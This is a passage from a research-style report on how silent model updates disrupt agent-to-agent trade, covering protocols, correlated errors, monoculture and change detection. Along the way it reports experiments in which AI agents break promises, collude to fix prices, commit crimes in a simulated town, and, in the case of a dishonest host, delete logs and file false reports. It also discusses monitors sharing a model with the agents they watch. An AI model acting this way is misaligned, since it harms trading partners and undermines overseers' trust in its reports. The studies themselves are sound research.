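An experiment in *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an update because it replaced a model in a team that had already learned to work together. Three agents, running on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, took turns writing in a shared text to solve competition mathematics problems. After 20 stages of training, the researchers replaced the smallest model with Qwen3-8B, a newer model about five times its size.

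The team's accuracy immediately fell by 18.3 percentage points. The researchers traced much of the drop to differences in format and fixed these one by one. Each row of the table adds one fix to those in the rows above, and the last column gives the accuracy after 20 more stages of training.

| Repairs | Immediate drop, in points | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 58.2% |
| The same system prompt for every agent | 12.1 | 67.5% |
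| No visible reasoning | 8.7 | 73.1% |
| One format for tool calls | 6.2 | 76.8% |
| Training to imitate the old agent | 2.9 | 85.3% |

The system prompt caused trouble because Qwen2.5 set-ups may add a default prompt when the deployer supplies none, while Qwen3 set-ups may not. Some Qwen3 configurations also write their reasoning into the shared text in marked blocks, which the Qwen2.5 agents would not have produced. For tool calls, the researchers added a small adapter that converted every call to the same JSON format.

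The last repair dealt with habits that no format could capture. Before the new model joined the team, the researchers fine-tuned it on the old agent's replies to 500 situations from the old team's work. They stopped when the two models gave similar probabilities to each next token.

Format repairs removed about two thirds of the initial drop, and imitation removed a little over half of what remained. These shares might have differed if the researchers had made the repairs in another order. Still, a written standard for prompts and messages could apparently have prevented much, but not all, of the damage.

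The team had one owner and one goal, and the owner knew when the swap happened. A buyer could build an adapter for its supplier's new message format, but it could not fine-tune the supplier's model.

Xie and colleagues also found that habits go out of date when teammates change one after another. A common way to train a team is to record conversations and use them to update each agent in turn. By the time the last agent learns from the recordings, its teammates no longer behave as they did then. With two agents, this method reached 82.1% accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, and recording new conversations after each update reached 83.5%. With eight agents, accuracy was 58.7% with the original recordings and 87.9% with new ones. A buyer's agent that learns from last year's order history may have a similar problem if several of its suppliers have changed models since.

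### Giving messages a fixed form

A message schema lists the fields a message must contain and the kind of value each may hold. If an order contains `quantity: 12` and `unit: box`, the supplier's agent doesn't have to guess what "12" means. The fields can come in any order because each value has a name. If an offer has a true-or-false field called `final`, the buyer's agent doesn't have to infer from the politeness of the supplier's wording whether the price is negotiable.

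The best-known standard for messages between agents is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025 and which more than 150 organisations now support. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the version that A2A's developers finalised in March 2026. That version standardises the agent card, a public file in which an agent describes itself; the task, a unit of work; the message, which carries what agents write to each other; and the artifact, which is what a task produces.

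Every task has a state, which removes most of the guessing about what silence means. A task can be submitted, in progress, completed, failed, rejected or cancelled. It can also pause until the other side logs in or supplies more information. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines "input required" as the state in which the agent needs more from the user before it can go on. The buyer's agent can check the state instead of inferring from an hour's silence that the supplier has agreed.

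A2A also turns some mistakes into visible errors. The buyer's agent gets a named error if it sends another message about a finished task, or if it uses a version of the protocol that the supplier's agent doesn't support. A change to the protocol therefore tends to produce a visible error, whereas a change of model does not.

The move to version 1.0 also produced a good example of Hyrum's law. Under version 0.3, an agent could mix a quick reply with updates about a task, and the server software accepted it. Version 1.0 rejects this as an error. Ghumare calls it the most common problem developers have when moving real agents to the new version. Some developers had evidently come to rely on the old behavior, but they could at least see from the error what had broken.

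A2A doesn't standardise offers or orders. A message can contain structured data or free text, so "12, as usual" is valid. Two companies that want a `unit` or `final` field have to agree on it themselves. The protocol is also designed to hide the other agent's model, memory and tools. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines the agent card's required version field as the version of the agent.

The states are only as reliable as the agent that reports them. If a new model marks an order as completed when it has only reserved the stock, the buyer receives a valid message with the wrong content.

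### Agreements that agents write themselves

Companies can't write a standard for every kind of trade in advance. Agora, another protocol, lets agents write some of these standards themselves. In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) explain that Agora's agents negotiate "protocol documents", which describe how they will communicate. Each document has a unique identifier, and agents that have never met can reuse it. Under Agora's design, agents use ordinary language for rare matters and switch to fixed routines for frequent ones.

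In the parts trade, the two agents could notice that they exchange the same forecast every week and write a document that fixes its units and layout. After an update, the supplier's new model could look up the document by its identifier, even if it had lost its predecessor's notes. This protects the convention against lost memory, but not the buyer against a model that reads the document differently or ignores it. Agora's design assumes that agents cooperate, and Anbiaee and colleagues note that it has no explicit threat model (an account of who might attack the system and how).

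Contracts go further because they can make a promise binding. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had language models play a board game in which each step uses up a chip of the tile's colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. A player can promise to supply the chip for a later step by its partner, but nothing forces it to keep the promise.

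Without contracts, the models broke 32% of these promises on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1%, and the small model Qwen-3-30B broke 94%. Some promises failed only because the player had run out of chips. Even so, a partner that had learned to trust Haiku's promises would be in a bad position if Qwen replaced it under the same name.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the game began. In one version, a judge model turned their agreement into a short JSON file listing who would pay for whom on which tile. Both players had to accept the file, and the game made each payment automatically. In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the judge reread the whole negotiation on every turn to decide whether the agreement covered the move.

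On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal in 79% of games with the JSON contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with the ordinary-language contract. The two contracts covered similar numbers of tiles, and neither covered quite enough. Players with an ordinary-language contract seemed to think they were already safe, since they proposed only 1.4 further trades per game, compared with 3.0 under the JSON contract. A vague agreement can therefore be worse than none if it stops the agents from settling what it leaves undecided.

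With automatic payment, the model doesn't decide whether to keep a promise, so a new model can't break the promises its predecessor made this way. The ordinary-language contract doesn't give the same protection, because its meaning depends on the judge, and a silent update to the judge could change what existing contracts require. With the JSON contract, the judge interprets the agreement once, and both players see the result before they accept it.

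The study didn't test updates of either kind. Each game stood alone, and each model played only against a copy of itself.

### Checking rules where agents meet

Automatic execution requires a system that both companies trust. If the supplier runs that system, the buyer has to trust the supplier. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested an alternative called CoordX. They have an interest in the result, because two of them designed the CoordX protocol and all three designed its rule system. They registered their hypotheses in advance, reported every run and published their data.

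Under CoordX, every action is a signed entry in a record that all the parties hold. Each party checks every entry on its own computers against a rule written in advance, and an invalid action never takes effect.

The researchers tried this in a simulated town of ten agents on one of xAI's Grok models. Four of the agents' 39 tools (punching, intimidation, theft and arson) counted as crimes. Signed entries with no rule made little difference. Runs averaged 8.7 crimes with signatures and 12.3 without, and individual runs varied widely. When a rule blocked the four tools, no crimes occurred, although the agents attempted 87 in three runs.

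In a later test, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which, the host, ran the central system. When the host was honest, the central system stopped every crime, as CoordX did. In other runs, the host let its own agents' crimes through, deleted them from the log and filed false reports against others. Its agents then committed 71 crimes in five runs, and the host upheld all 55 of its false reports. When the organisations checked entries for themselves, the same tricks led to no crimes and no false convictions.

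A signed record would settle disputes between the buyer and supplier about who sent which offer. In their dispute over the short delivery, each side had a log that showed the other at fault, and a shared record would at least give them the same facts to argue from. The signature would prove that the buyer's agent wrote "12", but not that the agent meant 12 boxes.

A rule could limit the damage from some misreadings. Suppose both companies had agreed that no price may rise by more than 10% in a week unless a person approves it. Since the last price was $1,040, the system would have refused any unapproved order above $1,144. The buyer's agent would still have misunderstood the phrase, but the system would have refused its $1,150 order and somebody would have looked into it.

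Such rules have to anticipate the ways an agent can cause harm. In one run of the simulation, the agents used up a limited allowance for intimidation and switched to punching. If a rule stops a supplier's new model from raising its price, the model might instead deliver late or send lower-quality parts.

The tests used a single Grok model, and one agent, which was instructed to create conflict, committed most of the crimes. The researchers never replaced a model, let anyone attack the protocol itself, or measured how much useful work the rules prevented. A shared record also reduces privacy somewhat, because every party keeps a copy of every entry.

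### What written rules leave to the model

The same schema can carry a generous offer or a stingy one. A discount field fixes how the supplier's agent writes a discount, but the model decides whether the buyer gets one. The model also decides the tone of messages and how to interpret terms that the companies deliberately leave open. If a contract promises "prompt" delivery for "urgent" orders, the old model may have arranged same-day shipping for any order marked urgent, while the new one sends equally valid messages but waits for evidence of an emergency.

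In Wyse and colleagues' results, the model still mattered when a contract was available. Models accepted the contracts they negotiated 86% of the time on average, but Haiku 4.5 accepted only 67%. In another version of the game, the players negotiated how many points one would give the other for reaching the goal. On boards where only one player needed help, 39% of these contracts gave points to only one player, compared with 74% for the two Qwen models. After an update, a supplier's agent could therefore refuse a contract that its predecessor would have accepted, or demand much more for it.

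To test the effect of better information, Yao and colleagues put both agents' projects into the system prompts for pairs of GPT-5 Mini and Qwen, so that neither agent had to explain its needs. Misunderstandings about the partner's situation fell from 37.5% of rounds to 1.0%, as judged by another language model. But the agents still broke agreements they had just made in 13.8% of rounds, compared with 14.8% before, and they reached the best joint result no more often.

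In some cases, an agent proposed a division, heard the other accept it, and then worked out a new order as if the conversation hadn't happened. A schema would have recorded the agreement accurately but wouldn't have made the agent follow it. To prevent this, the system has to carry out the agreement itself or refuse an order that contradicts it.

### When an informal habit is good enough

Habits have advantages. In Yao and colleagues' games, steady partners needed only 1.6 rounds on average to reach their first best joint result, with no schema for their conversation. Under strong conflict, pairs that could talk freely earned 63.2% of the maximum, compared with 18.0% for pairs that could only place orders. The designers of a form with fixed fields would have had to anticipate whatever the pairs needed to discuss.

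Explicit agreements can also make agents less flexible. When Yao and colleagues gave both agents full information, the agents agreed on a plan early and stuck to it. The share of mediocre results that they repeated in the next round rose from 23.1% to 46.7%. Wyse and colleagues warn that their automatic contracts may do worse in changeable conditions, where nobody can foresee every outcome.

Whether a habit is worth replacing with a written rule depends on what it would cost if it broke. In an invented example, the supplier's model changes once a year, each update has a one in five chance of breaking a particular habit, and the buyer notices after eight orders. If the misread phrase costs $110 an order, the expected cost of relying on it is 0.2 × 8 × $110, or $176 a year. Two companies could easily spend more than that on developers' time to agree on a `final` field. For a supplier with 50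 similar customers, the expected cost is $8,800 a year, and a common field looks cheap. Standards therefore seem to pay off when many companies share them, and a single pair of agents may sensibly leave most of its habits unwritten.

A supplier can also discourage reliance on habits it doesn't want to keep. The programming language Go varies the order in which programs go through the entries of a map, a common data structure, so that programmers don't come to depend on a particular order. A supplier's agent could vary its phrasing in the same way, though its customers would then lose a signal that may have been useful to both sides.

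An easier option is for the buyer's agent to ask "Is that your final price?" before it acts on a phrase. Yao and colleagues suggest that longer conversations helped Sonnet cope with changing partners, since the Sonnet pairs used more of their messages and did no worse when the partner changed. This evidence is weak because it comes from only three models. But asking takes only one message, and the buyer doesn't need to know whether the supplier's model has changed.

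## When many agents share one updated model

When a provider moves an alias to a new snapshot, every agent that calls the alias changes, and the parts supplier's agent may be one of thousands. A correlated shift is a change in the behaviour of many agents at once because they share an updated model. If a few models are popular enough, a correlated shift can affect much of a market. In May 2026 ChatGPT had 46.4% of the market for AI assistants, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution*. These figures are only a rough guide to how far one update reaches, because they cover people who use assistants, not companies' agents, and each provider serves several models.

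Agents that share a model may act alike, and they may also change together when the provider updates it. Nearly all the evidence is about agents acting alike. One experiment with shopping agents measured how a version change shifted demand between products, but we can only infer how the rest of a market would respond.

### How correlation adds up

Suppose each of N agents fails with probability p, where failing could mean misreading an order or refusing a valid one. Count a failure as 1 and a success as 0. Each agent's result then has variance p(1−p), and two agents whose results have correlation ρ have covariance ρp(1−p). The share of agents that fail is the sum of the results divided by N. Its variance is therefore the sum of N variances and N(N−1) covariances, divided by N²:

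Variance of the failing share = p(1−p)[1/N + (1−1/N)ρ]

The table gives the standard deviation, which is the square root of this variance, in percentage points for p = 0.05.

| Number of agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 11.5 | 16.2 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 9.9 | 15.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 9.8 | 15.4 |

When agents fail independently, good and bad luck average out, so the share of 1,000 agents that fails is very steady. When failures are correlated, the 1/N term still shrinks as N grows, but the other term approaches ρ. At a ρ of 0.5, going from 10 agents to 1,000 hardly makes that share steadier.

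Suppose a buyer has one main supplier and two backup suppliers, and each supplier's agent fails on 5% of days. If the failures are independent, all three agents fail together about one day in 8,000. But suppose that on half of all days, chosen at random, the three agents have identical results because they share a model, and on the other days their results are independent. The correlation between any two agents' failures is then 0.5, and all three fail together about one day in 40. The backup suppliers therefore protect the buyer much less than they would if all failures were independent.

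An update can create this kind of correlation even among agents whose failures are independent under any one version. Suppose 90% of new versions make each agent fail on 1% of orders, and the other 10% make it fail on 41%. Before the update, each agent's chance of failing is still 5%. Once the new version is running, the failures are independent, so comparing the agents then would show no correlation. But all 1,000 agents get the same version, so the share that fail will be close to either 1% or 41%. For someone planning before the update, ρ is 0.3 and the standard deviation of that share is 12 percentage points. A test that compares agents at one moment can therefore miss the risk that they will all change together.

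### How alike copies of one model act

In its August 2026 study of agent groups, Anthropic reported several cases of agents making the same choices. In an early version of the exercise in which agents built a fantasy game, 30 copies of one model came online at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch, a separate line of work on the code, with the same name, `mvp-game-loop`. In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, more than half of the agents chose one of two projects, and those with similar projects hit similar failures.

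The habit that produced duplicate names did more damage when the agents shared a scarce resource. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other means of coordinating. They soon wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Asking often is a sensible tactic for one agent and might have gone unnoticed if only one had tried it.

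In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly reduced their total reward. If they had defected at different times, some cooperation might have continued.

Anthropic also ran a pricing game with three to eight sellers, who all paid the same wholesale price and were each told to maximise their own profit. In the standard economic model, customers go to the cheapest seller, so competition pushes prices down towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate directly, they read each other's prices on a public listings board and matched them to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching alone is weaker evidence of it, because hard competition between sellers with equal costs would also bring their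 prices together, though at a lower level.

These agents had nearly identical instructions and histories, and all ran on Claude models. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more, because they have different backgrounds and presumably different models. It still expects them to act more alike than people would in the same situation. The experiments did not change a model partway through, but they suggest that if a new version has a bad habit, many agents will show it in the same week.

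### How alike different models are

Different models also share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs did so about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and questions that were harder to guess, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

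Models with different brand names may also be the same model. When Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

The overlap can be even larger in law, where a wrong answer can mislead everyone for the same reason. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to identify which one.

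The correlation formula also gives a panel's effective size, which is the number of independent opinions it is worth. This is the number of members N divided by 1 + (N−1)ρ. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a mean error correlation of 0.206 among ten models that judged other models' answers, which made them worth 3.51 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth two independent votes.

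*Agreement Overstates Evidence* also compared two judges that differed only in training seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with a mean of 0.24 for different models, but were still far from identical. If the same holds for successive releases, a provider that retrains a model in the same way could still change which orders its customers' agents get wrong.

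*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) examines decisions instead of test answers. Seven models responded to 64 trading scenarios that varied in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements and analysts' views. The researchers subtracted the part of each model's response that the price gap explained and compared what was left. Averaging over any number of such models would remove only about half of this remaining variation. The responses of more capable models were more strongly correlated, while coming from the same provider made no significant difference.

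Seven models yield 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the study provides less evidence than 21 separate comparisons would. The remainder also includes reasonable behaviour, such as two models both considering an analyst's view. Still, Kim and colleagues found the same link with accuracy across far more models. Updates generally aim to make models more capable, so they may also make different providers' models more alike over time.

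### What an update did to shopping agents

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They told each agent to choose a good product for a typical person with no particular requirements. Claude Sonnet 4 bought the Fitbit Inspire fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each bought it about 25% of the time. GPT-4.1 also favoured products in the left-hand column, while Sonnet 4 favoured those in the two middle columns.

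During the study, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers reran part of the experiment with the same products, prices and ratings. The best-selling office lamp changed from TORCHSTAR to SUNMORY, and the best-selling toilet paper from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. A Fitbit Versa watch's share fell by 25.1 percentage points and a Kenmore washing machine's by 25.6. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top lowered its odds of selection by about 7% under the old version and raised them by about 80% under the new one.

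This is close to direct evidence about a correlated shift, because any shop whose customers all used the old version would have had the same change in demand when they switched. Google gave the new version its own name, so the update was not silent, but an agent using an alias could have switched without its owner noticing.

Allouah and colleagues also repeated their main experiment about seven weeks later, in September 2025, using the same model names. Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 behaved almost as before, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had a significantly stronger preference for the top row. The experiment can't show whether this was because Google had changed something behind the name.

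Real shoppers usually tell an agent more than these did, so the model's default preferences matter less. When the researchers told Sonnet 4 to ignore position and put price first, a 10% price cut raised a product's odds of being chosen by 81%, instead of about 20%. An update would presumably shift demand less when agents have such specific instructions. Some position effects remained, though, and telling the agents only to ignore position made little difference.

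Later models also differ in what they recommend. Latent Space's *Frontier AEO tracker* (2026) asked models to name companies in various categories, phrasing each question in six ways. In September 2026, five models named Stripe first for payments every time, while Muse did so only once. For corporate spending management, all seven models named Ramp every time. A change of model might therefore greatly reduce one company's sales without affecting another's.

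### One update in a market of buying agents

Human customers have different tastes, and few change their minds at the same time. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) predicts less variety among AI buyers, because models tend to reproduce average preferences and the leading models are trained on similar data with similar methods.

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a purchasing agent that buys one box of bearings a week from one of eight suppliers. All the agents call the same alias. Under the old model, each agent picks supplier A 45% of the time, so A sells about 450 boxes a week. Then the provider moves the alias to a new version, and A's share falls by 25 percentage points, about as much as the Fitbit Versa's did.

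The next week, A sells about 200 boxes. Chance alone would rarely move its sales by more than about 30, so A can be sure that something has happened. But A hasn't changed its price or product, and nothing in its records explains the change in sales.

Each buying company sees almost no sign of the change. Its agent used to choose A nearly every other week and now chooses A about once in five. Even if the agent picked A at most once over the next eight weeks, the old model would have done the same about 6% of the time. The bearings still arrive and fit, so the company has little reason to investigate.

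Supplier A's sales agent now has to respond without information about the cause. It may cut its price, which would waste money if the new model is choosing A less often only because of A's place on the page. It may also rewrite its listing. Allouah and colleagues tested such rewrites. In one case, GPT-4.1 was asked to improve a mousepad's title using sales figures from buyers that also ran on GPT-4.1. The mousepad's share rose by 21.8 points among those buyers, by 5.3 among buyers on Sonnet 4, and by an insignificant 2.0 among buyers on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect. But where a seller has tuned its listing to one model, an update can remove most of the advantage.

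The other suppliers suddenly need 250 more boxes between them. If the new favourite runs out, the purchasing agents will probably turn to the same second choice. If they also keep resubmitting failed orders, the suppliers' systems could end up like Anthropic's job queue. If the suppliers' agents share a model with each other, several may cut or raise their prices in the same week for the same reason.

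The provider may then restore the old version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o within days. Demand would return to A, but A's agent would already have cut its price and rewritten its listing to attract buyers running the withdrawn update.

Experiments have tested parts of this sequence but not the whole. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) could come close with one change to its design. A seller's agent bids for 24 customers over many rounds and writes down its beliefs about what each one wants. Between rounds 31 and 40, twelve of the customers swap their preferences for two product features, each in a round chosen at random for that customer. If all twelve swapped in the same round, the experiment would resemble an update to a model that half of the customers share.

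### When sharing a model does harm

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for situations where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can lower the average quality of decisions even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than what each decision-maker would otherwise use, and even if nothing unexpected happens.

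Suppose a shared algorithm recognises a good job candidate 80% of the time, and each firm's own method does so 70% of the time. Each firm gains by adopting the algorithm. But if two firms both use it, a good candidate has only an 80% chance of being recognised by at least one of them, compared with 91% if the firms judge independently using their own methods.

Kim and colleagues tested a similar concern with real CVs and job descriptions. In their simulation, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interviews. If all 20 used the same ranking, 75% would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, so using different models greatly reduced the number without interviews, despite the models' shared errors. For suppliers that depend on purchasing agents, the equivalent would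 be failing to make any customer's shortlist.

Critics of the monoculture argument think the danger is smaller. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that everyone could share an ensemble, which combines many algorithms. In simulated hiring markets, a shared ensemble did best, separate algorithms were a close second, and a single ordinary algorithm did somewhat worse than either. The ensemble works because it has many independent estimates. Language models provide fewer, which is why the vote of 15 models on Colombian law did worse than the best one. An update to a shared ensemble would still reach everyone at once.

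*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much welfare is lost when firms share an algorithm in one model of a hiring market, and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk. This is reassuring about an algorithm that stays the same, but the result doesn't cover the week after the algorithm changes, when firms have arranged their business around the old one.

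Trading experiments by Ross and colleagues show that acting alike can be good or bad, depending on whether the agents are right. They simulated a market for one asset and replaced traders who bought and sold at random with language-model agents. The more agents took part, the more closely the price followed the asset's true value. They then gave every agent the same false commentary, claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were agents, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. Each condition had only three runs, but the effect is very large.

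Pricing error also differed between versions when the information was accurate. For an asset worth around 100, the error averaged 1.69 when every trader ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 when every trader ran on the more capable Sonnet 4.6, which traded more cautiously. If all the agents moved from Haiku to Sonnet, each owner would have a better model by most measures, but the market price would be slightly less accurate.

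### Updating together or in turn

Agents that share a version may find it easier to agree. Two agents picked at random from Anthropic's group of 30 would both have chosen the name `mvp-game-loop` about 35% of the time. This was a problem because each agent needed its own name, but it would have been a very good result if they had been trying to agree on one without talking. Choosing alike helps when agents need to match, as in reading "12" as boxes, and hurts when they need to divide something such as stock or bandwidth.

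If the buyer's and the supplier's agents both call the same model alias, they switch to the new model on the same night. Both may then start reading "12" as twelve single parts. Neither agent notices a problem with the order, because they still agree on what it means. Nobody discovers the mistake until someone at the buyer opens a nearly empty box. If only one agent had switched, the two readings would conflict, and one of the agents might ask about the order.

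The experimental evidence on whether matching versions work better together is mixed. Replacing one model hurt the team that solved mathematics problems, but mixed pairs did better than matched ones in Yao and colleagues' hardest negotiations. How much matching helps probably depends on how much the agents rely on unwritten habits.

When updates are staggered, a new version can also adapt to the old conventions, because most of its partners still follow them. If all the agents are updated at once, there may no longer be a majority that follows the old conventions for the new version to learn from.

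A hypothetical example illustrates the trade-off between a provider updating all of its agents at once and updating a tenth of them each week. Each week, every agent deals with one other agent chosen at random. Halfway through the gradual update, half of all pairs consist of agents on different versions. Over the whole update, each agent spends an average of 3.3 weeks dealing with a partner on the other version.

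Suppose that one new version in twenty is seriously faulty, and that someone notices after two weeks and restores the old one. Updating everyone at once exposes each agent to the faulty version for two weeks. The gradual plan exposes a tenth of the agents in the first week and a fifth in the second, an average of 0.3 weeks per agent. Since only one version in twenty is faulty, the gradual plan spares each agent 0.085 faulty weeks on average but adds about 3.2 mixed weeks. It is worthwhile if a faulty week does at least 37 times as much harm as a mixed week.

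That condition is easy to meet if the agents use a precise message schema, because mixed pairs then lose almost nothing. It may not hold among agents that depend heavily on habits. The calculation also assumes that a fault takes two weeks to notice under either plan, but a fault that affects only a tenth of the agents could take longer.

Deployers who pin their models stagger their updates without planning to, since each switches when it is ready. Retiring an old snapshot reduces this staggering, because every deployer still using it has to switch by the same date.

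### What a mix of models costs

A mix of providers protects better against shared updates than against shared mistakes. Two companies' models may make many of the same errors, as both Kim and colleagues and Ross and colleagues found, but the companies rarely update their models at the same time. In the earlier example, 1,000 agents on one model had a 10% chance of an update that raised their failing share to 41%. If the agents were spread evenly over four models with independent updates, the standard deviation of the failing share would fall from 12 percentage points to 6. The chance of at least one bad update would rise to 34%, but a single bad update would raise the overall failing share to only 11%.

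A company that wants this protection for its own agents has to test and maintain each model separately, and some of its agents will run on a model that isn't the best available. A prompt that works well on one model may need changes for another. The company's partners also have to get used to its agents having different styles.

Using a second model for monitoring is relatively cheap. If the supplier's agent and the monitor that checks its offers call the same alias, one update can change both at once. William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that monitors should always run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family, because misbehaviour can correlate across copies of a model.

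A company that uses a less capable model to add variety to the market gets little of the benefit. Ross and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, in which each deployer has reason to pick the most capable model even if everyone would be better off with a mixture. The buyer of bearings, for example, has no reason to choose a slightly worse purchasing agent to make supplier A's sales steadier.

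## Detecting that a counterparty's model has changed

Whether anyone notices a silent update depends on what they can see. The parts supplier is a customer of its model provider, so it can send the model as many test prompts as it likes through the API, and some APIs also return token probabilities with each answer. The buyer sees only its conversation with the supplier's agent.

Researchers have built cheap, sensitive tests for API customers and used them to find what look like real changes in models. For counterparties, the evidence consists of one closely related experiment and some well-established statistics. None of the studies below tested whether one agent would notice a silent update to another.

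### Reading the probabilities behind one token

Before a language model writes a token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, usually for 5 to 20 tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses these logarithms to detect model changes.

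The customer sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log probabilities. It does this, say, ten times, and ten more times later. The log probabilities vary a little even if the model hasn't changed, because the server processes each request alongside other customers' requests and may use a different machine each time. So the test averages each token's log probability over the ten early replies and over the ten later ones, then takes the mean gap between the two averages across all tokens.

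To test whether that gap is bigger than chance would produce, the customer pools the twenty replies, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates the gap. If only 1% of the random splits give a gap at least as large as the real one, an unchanged model would rarely have produced it.

One token is enough because changes such as fine-tuning usually alter all of a model's weights, which also affects its answers to unrelated prompts. Chauvin and colleagues tried the test on 290 altered versions of five small open models and compared it with a quiz of 100 algebra questions and an older method called model equality testing. The table gives each test's AUC, the chance that it scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

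| Test | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra quiz | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the top two tests overlap, so price is the clearer advantage. But log probability tracking was much better at finding tiny changes. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while model equality testing needed half of them to be removed. All three tests had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights very little.

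A change that small would hardly affect a parts order. A customer can use the test to detect that something has changed, but not what changed or whether it affects anyone.

Chauvin and colleagues then ran the test on real services. For more than four months, they sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider. They compared each day's replies with the previous day's and flagged a suspected change only when the difference was at least twelve standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

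Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. Customers might expect these models to stay the same, since anyone can download them. The other three changes were at Azure and xAI. Azure, xAI and OpenAI together had 37 of the endpoints, with about 0.3 changes per endpoint per year, compared with about 1.1 for the rest. OpenAI's own 19 endpoints had no changes, which is encouraging for deployers who pin OpenAI's snapshots.

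No provider confirmed any of the changes. The researchers asked four providers about earlier cases. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius wouldn't give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 changes was probably superficial, because the probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to them changed.

The method works only on endpoints that expose probabilities. On the routing service OpenRouter, 23% of the endpoints that responded exposed them. Access is shrinking among the leading models. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Anthropic's Claude models have never returned log probabilities, and Google's Gemini stopped returning them with version 3.0 Pro. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations and for at most 5 tokens, compared with 20 for GPT-4.1.

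### Tests that need only the text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that doesn't need token probabilities. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable. The customer sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its tokens, to zero, so the model should always pick the most probable token. Most prompts then get the same reply every time, but at a border input, small fluctuations in the server's arithmetic are enough to change which token ranks first, so the reply alternates between the two. Even a slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same one every time.

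To find border inputs, the customer sends many short random prompts three times each and keeps those that get different replies. It samples five of them 50 times each to learn their usual mix of replies, then sends each one three times at every later check. In laboratory tests, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing method that used only text reached 0.61 at a similar cost.

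The researchers found border inputs at 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. The method fails where the API hides the model's reasoning, because the customer can't see the first token. In a separate run, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One of them matched a change that the host Together AI had disclosed in its public changelog, which confirms the detection. Together AI had redirected the name of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

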